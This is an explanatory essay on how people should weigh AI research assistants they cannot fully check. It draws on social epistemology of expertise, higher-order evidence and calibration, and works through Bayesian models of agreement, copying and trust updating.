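# Compounding epistemic uncertainty when people rely on AI tools they cannot fully evaluate

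## Relying on an AI tool you cannot fully evaluate

People now ask AI systems questions that they could not answer, or properly check, on their own. To decide how far to believe an answer, they must judge how reliable the system is, but the system may already have influenced that judgement by selecting the evidence they see or explaining it to them. Compounding epistemic uncertainty occurs when doubt about the tool and doubt about one's own ability to assess it each make the other harder to resolve. ("Epistemic" means relating to knowledge and the grounds for belief.) Philosophers of expertise, psychologists who study confidence and researchers who test AI models have each worked on parts of the problem.

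An analyst at a school authority might ask an AI assistant whether published studies support the claim that later school start times raise exam marks. The assistant returns a page of clear prose with a dozen citations and concludes that the studies moderately support the claim. She then has to decide whether to include that conclusion in her briefing.

Someone who asks an AI assistant to summarize research may not know whether the answer is right, how often the assistant is right on similar questions, or how well she can tell a sound summary from a bad one. The last gap is easy to overlook because an answer that convinces her is hard to tell from a correct one. She could work out how reliable the assistant is by reading enough of its summaries if she judges them well, or rely on a trustworthy record of its results if she doesn't. Without good judgment or such a record, it is hard to know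 how much to trust the assistant.

### Four terms

The *reliability* of a source is how often it is right on a stated kind of question. The kind matters a great deal. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) brings together results for "deep research" agents, systems that search the literature and write a report with citations. On one set of 100 PhD-level tasks, the cited page supported the claim between 78% and 94% of the time, depending on the system. On another set, drawn from real use, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. (The graders used different measures, so some of the gap may come from the grading.)

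*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared agents' conclusions with those of published reviews. The best agent scored 0.337 out of 1 on a measure that combines how much of what it stated was right with how much of the review it recovered. The tested models date from 2025 and newer ones may well do better, which makes the score hard to apply to them. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that an update can change both the quality of a model's answers and its calibration, so a measurement holds for the version that the researchers tested.

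*Calibration* is how well confidence matches accuracy. When the match is perfect, 70% of the claims held at 70% confidence are true. Calibration is separate from reliability. An assistant that is right on 60% of questions and always gives its confidence as 60% is better calibrated but less reliable than one that is right on 90% and always gives 99%. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) likewise separates accuracy from honest signals of uncertainty. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that commercial models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports an extreme case, a small language model that runs on the user's own device. Its stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8 out of 100 but was no better than chance at separating its right answers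 from its wrong ones, so a reader could not use it to decide which answers to trust. The analyst's confidence in her own verdicts can be just as poorly calibrated.

An *independent check* of an answer is a test whose errors do not depend on the source of the answer. Asking the assistant whether it is sure is not an independent check. Opening the cited papers is much better, but if the assistant chose them, reading them may not reveal what it left out.

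An *evaluation standard* is the set of criteria a person or community uses to decide whether an answer is good enough to accept. The analyst might accept any answer whose citations exist and whose prose is coherent. An answer that meets this standard can still fail the stricter one set out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), which requires her to find the specific evidence behind each claim, confirm that it implies the claim, and check whether the answer addresses contrary evidence and other interpretations. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that a synthesis must distinguish consensus from repetition, since ten papers that all cite one original trial amount to one finding.

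How much this matters depends on the task. If a car won't start, and then does after a mechanic has worked on it, the owner has learned something about the mechanic without knowing anything about engines. But if the same owner were handed a proof in number theory, a good one would look the same to them as mechanically generated garbage. The philosopher Nguyen, who gives these examples in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls the first kind of domain "obvious" and the second "subtle". The analyst's question is closer to the subtle end, because there is no visible result, like a car starting, to show that a summary of the literature is correct.

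### Dependence on experts

People relied on sources they could not fully evaluate long before AI. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, noted that most of what anyone believes, for example that smoking causes lung cancer, rests on evidence they have never seen and perhaps could not follow. He argued that such a belief can still be rational when one person, B, has good reasons to believe that another, A, has good reasons to believe the proposition. B's reasons concern A, and learning that A has evidence for the proposition does not strengthen the case for the proposition itself. B can ask another expert to vouch for A, but this only lengthens the chain, which must still end with someone who has the evidence.

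Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. Making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. The teams then searched more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in their own article came about. Hardwig concluded that either people can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence themselves, or only the community knows them. Many readers will resist his other conclusion, that a rational layperson sometimes ought not to think for herself because her own casual inquiry would produce worse beliefs.

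That leaves open whom to defer to. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can justifiably choose between two experts who disagree, given that she has no usable opinions of her own in the field. He listed five kinds of evidence she might have:

- **The experts' arguments.** Most of the premises are beyond her. She may notice that one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, or that one replies faster and more smoothly, but a skilled debater can manage that without being right.
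- **Agreement from other experts.** This helps only if the others reached their views at least partly on their own.
- **Appraisals by other experts,** including degrees and licences. These rest on agreement too.
- **Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions and 5% of those with drug-company sponsors did. A bias common to a whole field is much harder for an outsider to see.
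- **Track records.** Goldman thought these might be the novice's best evidence. A prediction that only an astronomer can make today, of an eclipse on a given date, is one that anybody in the street can check when the date comes.

On agreement, Goldman gave a short proof. Suppose expert X asserts a hypothesis with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. The assertion favours the hypothesis by a ratio of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4, and a novice who began at even odds should move to 80%. When a second expert Y agrees, she should multiply by a further ratio:

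P(Y agrees | X asserts it, and it is true) ÷ P(Y agrees | X asserts it, and it is false)

If Y is as good as X and worked separately, this ratio is also 4, the total is 16, and she should move to about 94%. If Y is a disciple who repeats whatever X asserts, both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1, and she should stay at 80%. The same is true of a thousand disciples, and even of a Y who agrees only some of the time, if Y is no more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong.

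Goldman described his own conclusion as "decidedly mixed". Novices do have evidence, but often not much. His approach also assumes that novices should assess the experts rather than the issue itself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* criticizes the approach but grants that its followers had very good reasons for this assumption, since experts are much better trained than novices.

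### What is different about an AI tool

An AI assistant weakens several of Goldman's five sources of evidence for judging experts, because the same system serves many fields and many people. It answers an analyst's questions about school hours, a nurse's about drug doses and a lawyer's about precedent, and a good record in one of these fields is weak evidence of reliability in the others. If a colleague confirms the analyst's conclusion after asking the same assistant, the colleague may be like the disciple in Goldman's example who repeats a guru's view, and the likelihood ratio from the colleague's agreement may be close to 1.

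The assistant is also fluent whether it is right or wrong. Fluency is a weak sign of knowledge in human experts, but it is still useful because people who don't know the material often stumble. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the word "Epistemia" for the condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, and attributes it to language models having no internal means of forming or revising beliefs. The practical worry doesn't depend on that strong claim, only on the prose reading the same whether the answer is right or wrong. *From Fluent to Verifiable* describes one way this happens with citations. Given the claim that a treatment reduces a symptom, a system that retrieves papers by similarity of wording will find papers that mention both, whether they confirm the effect, refute it or study something else. A citation can therefore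 be real and on topic but contradict the claim, and the analyst has to read the paper to find out.

The third difference, which has no close parallel in Goldman, is that the tool can help produce the user's judgement of it. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), people read a claim, an AI system's verdict on it with a stated certainty, and an explanation. They could click to open the evidence the system had used, and then decided whether to rely on the verdict. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which includes the study, reports that participants consistently used the evidence to check the system. But they used it less when the explanation came as ordinary written prose, and went back to it when the prose seemed thin or flawed. So the system's text affected how much people checked, and a smooth explanation of a wrong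 verdict would not have shown them the flaws that prompted them to check more. Even when they did open the evidence, it was the same evidence the system had used.

### Reliance without trust

A human expert can also be held to account. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) builds an argument on this. Scientists cannot check all of each other's work, so they have to trust one another. Philosophers commonly distinguish trust from reliance, which can be disappointed but not betrayed. Only someone capable of taking responsibility can betray trust. Instruments have not been a problem so far, because a scientist who doesn't understand her microscope can trust the people who built it and do understand it. But many AI systems are what the philosopher Paul Humphreys called essentially opaque, meaning that no human, including their developers, could follow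 all the relevant steps in their workings. Scientists then have nobody to trust in the required sense and are left relying on the system blindly.

Koskinen considers three solutions, one of which is to drop trust and ask only for reliability. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend this position, which they call "computational reliabilism." They argue that scientists may rely on an opaque process if testing, expert knowledge and a history of successful use show that it consistently gives good results. Durán (2025) has since restated the position for algorithms, basing their reliability on many practices of specifying, coding, using and maintaining them. Koskinen agrees that this describes what scientists do, but objects that it leaves out responsibility.

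Another option is to accept the system as a kind of quasi-agent, on which scientists depend as they would on a colleague, although it cannot be held accountable for anything. This describes the gap but does not close it. The last option is to treat the scientist and the system together as one extended agent, with the human taking responsibility for the whole. In Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard's version, the human must be able to respond if something goes wrong. Koskinen replies that a scientist will notice when an image classifier labels a seagull as a toaster, but may well miss an equally bad error that is less absurd. Similarly, the analyst would notice an absurd citation but not a slightly misread one. Andy Clark's version requires no monitoring, since people don't monitor their own memories either. Koskinen answers that science does not accept an unexamined memory as a justification.

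Critics have objected to the argument in two ways. Peters, in *Living with Uncertainty*, points out that human minds are also opaque, so a strict demand for transparency would rule out trusting any scientist. Developers choose the training data, test the system and correct it, and Peters thinks they can take responsibility to a degree that varies with the remaining uncertainty. Koskinen answers that a scientist can publicly lay out everything others need to evaluate a conclusion, whatever went on in her head, but Peters thinks tools for explaining AI outputs can sometimes supply this too. *Of opaque oracles* instead denies that trust in the system's workings is necessary. It uses the example of AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures, and argues that what matters is that trustworthy researchers have established the system's reliability empirically.

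This last reply seems right about AlphaFold2, but it helps the analyst less. Laboratories can check a predicted protein structure against one determined by experiment. Someone would have to check summaries of education research in a similar way, and would need the skill she is unsure of in herself. Koskinen also concedes that opacity does no harm where the AI only suggests a hypothesis and the justification doesn't depend on the AI. If the analyst uses the assistant to find papers and then reads and weighs them herself, its opacity matters much less than if she adopts its verdict.

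### Two senses of "compounding"

Errors can compound along a chain of steps. The assistant searches for studies, selects some, extracts their findings, weighs them and writes a verdict. If each step goes right 95% of the time, independently of the others, and the verdict needs all five, then the verdict is sound about 77% of the time. Real steps can be far less reliable. *TaxoBench* (2026) tested seven research agents on finding the papers that experts had cited on a topic, and the best agent found about 21%. In a re-test, the best of three newer agents found about 25%. Careful reading later cannot recover a paper that the search missed, though the verdict may still be right if the papers it did find agree with the missing one.

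In the other sense, doubts compound because each makes the other harder to resolve. The analyst could check whether the assistant is reliable by judging a sample of its answers, but only if her judgement is sound. She could check her judgement against a source she has reason to believe, but the source she has at hand is the assistant. She can't multiply the error rates, as someone could for a chain of steps with known rates, because she doesn't know them. Nguyen describes a similar trap when people rely on human experts, in which a person's errors lead her to pick bad advisers, whose advice then reinforces the errors. He adds that this can happen even to honest people who are trying their best to find good advice.

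## How doubt about the tool combines with doubt about oneself

An analyst who agrees with the assistant's verdict after thinking it over will probably feel surer of her answer. How much surer she should be depends on how accurate she and the assistant each are, and on how independently she reached the same answer. A simple mathematical model with invented numbers can illustrate this, though it covers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether the published studies support a claim.

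Let *t* be the probability that the tool is right and *h* the probability that the analyst would be right on her own. With probability *c*, her verdict repeats the tool's, perhaps because its explanation persuaded her or because the studies it chose supported no other conclusion. Otherwise, she judges for herself and is no more likely to err when the tool is wrong than when it is right.

When the tool is right, she agrees with it if she copies, or if she judges for herself and gets the answer right. That has probability c + (1 − c)h. When the tool is wrong, she agrees if she copies or makes her own mistake, since a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. That has probability c + (1 − c)(1 − h). The chance that an answer they agree on is right is therefore

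t[c + (1 − c)h] ÷ {t[c + (1 − c)h] + (1 − t)[c + (1 − c)(1 − h)]}

Suppose the tool is right 80% of the time and the analyst 70%. If she never copies the tool's answer, an answer they agree on is 90% likely to be right. If she copies half the time, it is 84% likely. If she always copies, it is 80% likely, the same as the tool's answer alone. Most people who use an AI tool are probably somewhere between Goldman's independent expert, who never copies, and his disciple, who always does.

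Copying makes her more accurate here because the tool is better than she is. At c = 0.5, she is right 75% of the time instead of 70%. Grading her answers would show an improvement, even though her agreement had become a weaker check on the tool.

If she never copies, she disagrees with the tool on 38% of questions, and the tool is right on 63% of those. If she copies half the time, she disagrees half as often, but the tool is still right on 63% of those questions, because she disagrees only when she has judged for herself. So a disagreement should lower her trust in an answer just as much when she copies often as when she never copies.

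Forecasters face a related problem when they pool their estimates. The average of their probabilities is often too cautious, and moving it further from 50% can improve its calibration. But if the forecasters share a biased prior, meaning the same mistaken starting point, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and Peker and Wilkening (2022) warn in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs* that this adjustment can then make calibration worse.

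### When the tool's reliability is unknown

So far the analyst has known how good the tool is. Suppose instead that it is either good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 60% of the time), at even odds, and that she has only her own verdicts to tell her which. She should agree with a good tool more often than with a poor one. For a tool of reliability t, her rate of agreement is

c + (1 − c)[th + (1 − t)(1 − h)] = c + (1 − c)[(1 − h) + t(2h − 1)]

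Subtracting the rate for the poor tool from the rate for the good one leaves

(1 − c)(2h − 1)(0.9 − 0.6)

Everything she can learn about the tool from agreeing with it depends on this gap. The factor (1 − c) is how often she judges for herself, and (2h − 1) measures how much better than chance her judgement is. Because the formula multiplies them, copying and loss of skill shrink the gap more together than either does alone. If she copies half the time, the gap halves, and if her unaided accuracy also falls from 70% to 60%, it halves again.

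| Copying (c) | Accuracy alone (h) | Agreement with good tool | Agreement with poor tool | Belief in good tool after 20 agreements in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 66% | 54% | 98% |
| 0 | 0.6 | 58% | 52% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 83% | 77% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 79% | 76% | 68% |

The last column comes from multiplying likelihood ratios. In the top row, each agreement favours the good tool by 0.66 to 0.54, so twenty agreements favour it by about 55 to 1. In the bottom row, the ratio is only 0.79 to 0.76 per agreement, or about 2 to 1 after twenty. An analyst who assumes that she judges independently and has kept her skill will be 98% confident that the tool is good, whichever row describes her. If it is the bottom row, she is 30 percentage points too confident.

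A run like that, though, is much better evidence that she copies the tool than that the tool is reliable. If she never copied and h = 0.7, she would agree with even a good tool twenty times in a row only about once in 4,000 tries. If she copied half the time, it would happen about once in 40. So if she began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely, the run should convince her that she copies, and leave her about 82% confident that the tool is good.

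Real records are more mixed, and she would need many more questions. If the tool is good, reaching 98% confidence would take an average of about 130 questions in the top row and about 1,500 in the bottom row. If she always copies, or her own judgement is no better than a coin flip, the gap is zero and no number of questions would be enough.

Even these figures make her position look better than it is, because they assume she knows c and h. Suppose her unaided accuracy is 70% and she agrees with the tool 77% of the time. She would see this agreement rate if the tool were poor and she copied it half the time, or if the tool were good and she copied it about a third of the time. With a longer record of agreements and disagreements, she could estimate the rate more precisely, but she still could not tell which explanation was right. For that she needs information from outside the record, such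 as the right answers to some of the questions, or verdicts she wrote before seeing the tool's.

### Chains and corroboration

Shared errors make one source a weaker check on another, but they make a chain of steps more reliable. Suppose the earlier chain of research steps, each right 95% of the time, grows from five steps to ten. If the errors are independent, the final report is sound 60% of the time. If all ten steps fail on the same hard questions, it is sound 95% of the time, because a single error is enough to spoil a report and the other nine fall on reports that are already spoiled. In the worst case, no two steps ever fail on the same question, and only 50% of reports are sound.

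The analyst's check is useful when she is right about a question that the tool gets wrong, which happens less often if she and the tool tend to make the same errors. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of mistakes will together miss only 4% if their lapses are independent. If they overlook the same mistakes, they will still miss 20%, and the second review will catch nothing new.

An agent whose steps tend to fail together could therefore produce sound reports more often than one whose steps fail separately, yet be worse at catching its own mistakes. If it misreads a study when extracting the findings, and misreads it the same way when verifying the citation, the verification adds little.

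### Evidence about one's own judgement

If the analyst in the top row of the table learned that she copies the tool half the time, her confidence in it should drop from 98% to 82%. This is evidence about her own judgment, not about school start times or the tool. Philosophers call it *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about how well someone has judged a question rather than about the question itself. The model shows how much such evidence should change someone's confidence when every relevant quantity has a number. Philosophers have mostly argued about how it should change confidence in general, and whether it should at all.

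The standard example of doubt about oneself is a sleepless doctor. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, imagines a medical resident who has just diagnosed a patient and prescribed drugs when a nurse points out that he has been awake for 36 hours. He knows that tired people make mistakes, so he lowers his confidence until he can recheck his thinking. His lack of sleep has no bearing on what is wrong with the patient. A rested colleague who reached the same diagnosis from the same chart would have no reason to change her mind.

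Christensen thinks that people in this position must set aside, or "bracket", some of their own reasons, even good ones. He gives the example of a volunteer who solves an easy puzzle: all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, so Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then tell him that they put a drug in his coffee that ruins this kind of reasoning in 80% of people and doesn't affect the other 20%. Those it affects nearly always get the puzzles wrong, but they feel normal and defend their answers with great confidence. The volunteer may be immune, but he can't conclude this from the fact that his answer seems obviously correct, because the people the drug affects would reason in the same way.

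The analyst could easily make this mistake. If she worries that the assistant's prose has swayed her, rereading its answer and finding it convincing again doesn't help. In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen mentions a case closer to hers, in which someone draws a conclusion from statistical evidence and then learns that he is bad at statistical thinking.

It is harder to decide how much people should doubt their own judgement when they have no evidence of how reliable it is. A strict rule would have them lower their confidence unless they have independent reasons to trust their judgement, while a milder rule would have them do so only if they have independent reasons to think they are mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* reports that both Christensen and Vavova favour something like the milder rule, because the strict one leads to scepticism. The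 milder rule seems sensible for perception and memory, but less so for an analyst whose office has never recorded whether her verdicts were right, because it lets her keep her full confidence for as long as nobody checks.

### How far to lower one's confidence

The philosopher Roger White discussed, without quite defending, a rule that treats people like thermometers. Under this rule, a person's confidence in a conclusion should match how reliable she would expect herself to be, leaving aside the reasoning that led her to it. If she isn't sure how reliable she is, she takes an average. An analyst who thinks she is equally likely to be right 80% of the time or 60% of the time should be 70% confident. Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, call this rule Guess Calibration and test it on a hospital case.

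Anton, an anaesthesiologist, has to choose between dose A and dose B. He works through the medical evidence and correctly concludes that B is right. Then Sam, the cafeteria chef, tells him that he put reason-distorting mushrooms in Anton's frittata, and that doctors in this state pick the right dose only 60% of the time. Sam is mistaken, because the mushrooms were ordinary, but neither man has any reason to suspect this. Anton's colleague Anna has misread the same evidence and concluded that A is right, and Sam tells her the same thing.

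Under Guess Calibration, Anton should be 60% confident in B and Anna 60% confident in A, and both are then fully rational. Sliwa and Horowitz object that this ignores an important difference between them, since Anton read the evidence correctly and Anna didn't. The recommended confidence depends only on their guesses and their expected reliability, not on what the medical evidence supports.

They propose *Evidential Calibration* instead. When the evidence favours a claim over its denial, a person's confidence in the claim should equal the expected reliability of her educated guess that it is true. The evidence favours B, so Anton and Anna should both be 60% confident in B. Anton is, but Anna is 60% confident in A.

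This seems to be the better account of who has reasoned well, but it is hard to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* points out that Anna has no way to follow it. She thinks the evidence favours A. The news about the mushrooms gives her a reason to doubt this, but no way to find out that she should be 60% confident in B. An analyst who has misread the studies is in the same position.

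Sliwa and Horowitz also acknowledge that their rule takes account of which dose the evidence favours but not how strongly, so Anton should be 60% confident in the favoured dose whether the evidence alone would justify 70% or 99% confidence. They answer that strong support doesn't protect a belief from doubt about one's own reasoning. A valid proof supports its conclusion as strongly as anything can, but someone with reason to doubt her algebra should still hesitate. They have no settled answer for a person with reason to doubt all her reasoning at once, including her reasoning about how reliable she is. They also admit that their rule treats someone with no evidence about her own reliability the same as someone with ample evidence that she is perfectly reliable.

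Overall accuracy can also mislead anyone who ignores base rates. Suppose only 10 in every 100 claims that reach the analyst have real support in the literature, and she judges 80% of claims correctly whether or not they have support. She will accept 8 of the supported claims and 18 of the others, so only 31% of the claims she accepts are supported.

### Correcting confidence with a calibration curve

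A single reliability figure also doesn't show how accuracy varies with confidence. Someone might be right 60% of the time when she feels 60% sure, but only 70% of the time when she feels 90% sure. In *Second Guessing*, Roush bases a rule for self-correction on this variation. Her example is an eyewitness who is 95% confident that John is the murderer, then learns from psychologists that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident.

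Let P(q) be a person's degree of belief in a claim q, and let PR stand for objective probability. Her *calibration curve* is

PR(q | P(q) = x) = y

In words, when she believes q to degree x, the objective probability of q is y. If she is perfectly calibrated, y equals x at every level of confidence. Roush's rule for someone who learns a point on her own curve is

P_new(q) = P_old(q | P_old(q) = x and PR(q | P_old(q) = x) = y) = y

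She should move her confidence from x to y. Roush derives this from the philosopher David Lewis's *Principal Principle*, the principle that a person's confidence in a claim should match what she takes its objective probability to be. Suppose the eyewitness knows that she is 95% confident and that identifications made at 95% confidence are right, say, 70% of the time. She should then take the objective probability to be 70% and lower her confidence to 70%. If she learned that she was usually underconfident, she should raise her confidence by the same rule.

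Anna can follow this rule by looking up how often she is right at her current level of confidence in A and adopting that figure as her new confidence. She may still favour the wrong dose, but less strongly. Her reading of the medical evidence still counts, because it determined her initial confidence and so which point on the curve applies. Anton gets no credit under this rule for being right, which a supporter of Evidential Calibration will count against it. But for someone who has to decide what to write in a briefing, the rule seems more useful than a standard she can't tell whether she has met.

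Roush's approach also deals with a puzzle about *anti-expertise*. An anti-expert about a claim either believes it when it is false or fails to believe it when it is true. A consistent person who knows her own beliefs can't think this about herself, because she would have to think the claim false if she believes it and true if she doesn't. Milder self-criticism raises the same problem. Someone who knows her own mind can't coherently be more than 99% sure of a claim and also think there is more than a 5% chance that she is this sure of it and it is false.

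Andy Egan and Adam Elga concluded that people who get evidence of their own anti-expertise should change their beliefs and not think of themselves as anti-experts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that this removes the reason for the change, since it is hard to see why someone should revise her present judgement if she never admits that it is unreliable. Roush avoids the problem by separating a person's confidence from its track record. "I am 90% sure" and "such claims are true 40% of the time when I am 90% sure" conflict with the Principal Principle, but they don't contradict each other, and her rule resolves the conflict. The rule requires that a person be less than perfectly certain or less than perfectly accurate about her own degree of belief in the claim, which seems a minor restriction. In the agreement model, an analyst who is right less than half the time on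 her own is much like an anti-expert, and her agreement should count against the tool unless she always copies it.

### Keeping a belief while doubting its support

All these rules assume that evidence of bad reasoning should change what people believe about the world. Lasonen-Aarnio (2013) argues in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat* that no such principle can hold in every case. Suppose a correct rule of reasoning requires Suzy to believe something, and she does. She then gets misleading evidence that she reasoned badly. She still has her original evidence, so the rule still applies and she ought to keep the belief. But if evidence of bad reasoning defeats beliefs, she also ought to suspend judgement.

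Lasonen-Aarnio considers three ways out:

- **One master rule** could cover every possible situation, with all the exceptions built in. It would be too complicated for anyone to grasp, and nobody could ever have good reason to doubt it, which is odd if all other reasoning is open to doubt.
- **A real dilemma** would mean that Suzy goes wrong whatever she does. But most people who take higher-order evidence seriously think that lowering her confidence is the better choice, and the conflicting rules don't explain why.
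- **A ranking** could put the rule about bad reasoning above the others. But Suzy might have evidence that the ranking is wrong, or that she has misapplied it. The ranking then needs another above it, and so on forever, unless it ends in a rule that nobody may doubt.

She concludes that a belief can be rational even when its holder has what looks like strong evidence that it isn't. Other philosophers have reached similar positions, which Sliwa and Horowitz call "level-splitting" because they separate beliefs about the world from beliefs about one's own reasoning. One argument for separating them is that they concern different things. Anton's medical evidence is about doses and the chef's confession is about Anton, so perhaps he should be very confident in B and also think that his evidence may well not support it. Brian Weatherson adds that a norm still applies to someone who has evidence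 that she has broken it.

The trouble shows when Anton acts, because he would have to say that he probably has no right to be so confident but that B is the correct dose, and then inject it. It gets worse if he does this with many patients. Because he is confident in every dose, he can count each one as a success, notice that his record is far better than 60%, and conclude that the mushrooms never affected him, all without checking whether any dose was correct. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. An analyst does something very similar if she scores the assistant by whether she agrees with it and scores herself by whether it agrees with her.

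Defenders of higher-order evidence have also answered Lasonen-Aarnio. Conee objects in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment* that one of her supporting arguments relies on an assumption she can't justify. Skipper argues in *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas* that one can accept higher-order defeat without accepting epistemic dilemmas. Christensen accepts the dilemmas, and thinks that lowering one's confidence is still the best response available even though it isn't fully rational. Sliwa and Horowitz concede a little to the other side, because their rule implies that Anton should think his 60% might be right or too high, but is certainly not too low.

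Lasonen-Aarnio's argument makes it doubtful that any simple rule covers every case of self-doubt, but it gives the analyst little reason to ignore her own doubts. If the analyst has read the studies correctly, her confidence may be rational in Lasonen-Aarnio's sense, but she doesn't know whether she has. Lasonen-Aarnio also holds that people who disregard evidence of their own errors are unreasonable, because doing so is a bad habit for anyone who wants true beliefs. In practice, this is close to what Lasonen-Aarnio's opponents recommend.

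### Why an old curve may no longer fit

Roush's rule is only as reliable as the calibration curve it uses. Suppose the analyst kept records before her office adopted the assistant, and found that the claims she held with 90% confidence were true 80% of the time. She now reads the assistant's summary of the research on school hours, is 90% confident, and uses those earlier records to correct her confidence to 80%.

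This assumes that she still becomes 90% confident the way she used to, by reading studies and finding them strong. She may now become that confident because the summary was clear. Suppose half of her 90% judgements still come from her own reading and are right 80% of the time, while the other half come from adopting the assistant's verdict on questions she couldn't have settled herself. If those are right 60% of the time, her 90% judgements are now right 70% of the time overall, and the old curve leaves her overconfident. If they are right 90% of the time, the overall figure is 85%, and the old curve makes her too cautious. She can't tell from the old records which of these errors she is making.

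The curve can also move for other reasons. She may hand the easy questions to the assistant and keep the hard ones, or take on topics she would once have left alone. Her own reading may get worse with less practice. The developer may also update the model, and then even a curve she measured last spring, when she was already using the assistant, could be out of date.

Roush's account of when to stop second-guessing oneself helps show what the analyst would need. Someone who has corrected her confidence from 90% to 80% might wonder whether 80% is right. To find out, she should look at past cases in which she made that same correction, and there will be fewer of these than cases in which she started at 90%. Each further correction needs a narrower set of cases, so she should stop when the records run out, which Roush suspects often happens after one step. In general, Roush thinks people should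 use the most specific group of past cases that they have data on and reason to think relevant.

For the analyst, that means cases in which she became 90% confident after reading this assistant's summary on this kind of question. She has none when she starts using the assistant, and she can add one only when she finds out whether the claim was true.

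## Estimating reliability when the right answer never arrives

The analyst may wait years to find out whether later school start times raise exam marks, and she may never find out whether the assistant summed up the studies correctly. She will form a view of the assistant's reliability anyway. If she learns the right answers to some questions, she can revise her trust according to whether the assistant got them right, which is *outcome-based updating*. Without those answers, she can revise it according to how well the assistant's claims fit what she already believes, which is *expectation-based updating*.

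*Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) illustrates outcome-based updating with a new pregnancy test. The test's makers try it on many women, wait to see who is pregnant, and count how often it was positive for those who were and for those who weren't. Dividing the first rate by the second shows how informative a positive result is. But this method needs a recurring, observable outcome, which a court hearing one witness to one crime doesn't have.

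Outcome-based updating also assumes that people can observe outcomes directly. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, point out that nobody observes a pregnancy directly, only a growing belly and later a baby. This matters little for pregnancy tests but more for the analyst, whose best available "outcome" might be a specialist's opinion of the same studies.

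When a stranger tells them that the Earth is flat, most people mainly think less of the stranger, though they may also find the claim slightly more likely than before. This is called expectation-based updating. Some philosophers consider it a rational way to handle testimony, and experiments in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) support the idea that people update this way.

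### A worked disagreement

Suppose the analyst is 80% confident that the published studies support the claim about start times. She thinks the assistant's accuracy on such questions is equally likely to be 90% or 50%, which averages to 70%. The assistant answers that the studies don't support the claim.

If they do support it, she had a 30% chance of getting this answer, and if they don't, a 70% chance. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, her confidence in the claim becomes

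(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

The answer also tells her something about the assistant. Given what she believes, a 90% reliable assistant would give this answer with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and a 50% reliable one with probability 0.5. Her confidence that she has the better assistant therefore falls from 0.50 to

0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.5) ≈ 0.34

Her trust falls by the same amount whether or not she read the studies correctly. If she misread them and the assistant was right, its answer should have raised her trust. The table shows how the same answer changes her trust depending on what she knows or believes about the claim.

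| Her position on the claim | Trust in the better assistant after it answers "no" |
|---|---|
| She learns that the claim is true | 0.17 |
| 80% confident that it is true | 0.34 |
| No opinion (50%) | 0.50 |
| 20% confident that it is true | 0.60 |
| She learns that the claim is false | 0.64 |

The top and bottom rows show outcome-based updating. In the rows between them, she uses her own opinion in place of the outcome, so her revised estimate of the assistant's reliability is only as good as that opinion. When she has no opinion, she learns nothing about the assistant's reliability from its answer, even though these are the questions on which she most needs to know it.

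### What simulations found

The philosopher Erik Olsson built a general version of this calculation, in which the source could have any reliability from 0 to 100%. Let *b* be the agent's confidence in a claim and *E* the average reliability it expects. When the source affirms the claim, the new confidence is

E·b ÷ [E·b + (1 − E)(1 − b)]

and the agent multiplies the weight it gave to each possible reliability *x* by

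[x·b + (1 − x)(1 − b)] ÷ [E·b + (1 − E)(1 − b)]

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, used simulations to compare an agent that revised its trust in a source by Olsson's formula with one that always assumed the source was right about two-thirds of the time. The benchmark was an ideal agent that knew the source's real reliability. In each run, an agent received ten reports from one source about whether a single hypothesis was true. The researchers varied the source's real reliability from always wrong to always right, ran each combination of settings 1,000 times, and scored the agent's final confidence by its squared distance from the truth.

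Von Sydow and colleagues report that an agent that revised its trust in a source performed very similarly to one that guessed the source's reliability once and kept that guess. With good sources, the agent that revised its trust did slightly worse.

Misjudging a source's reliability often does little harm. Hahn and colleagues note that beliefs still converge on the truth if the agent is right about which way each piece of evidence points and the pieces are independent. Suppose a source is right 80% of the time, but an agent thinks it is right two-thirds of the time. Each "yes" should multiply the agent's odds by four, but the agent only doubles them. With enough independent reports, the agent will still reach the right answer, but more slowly.

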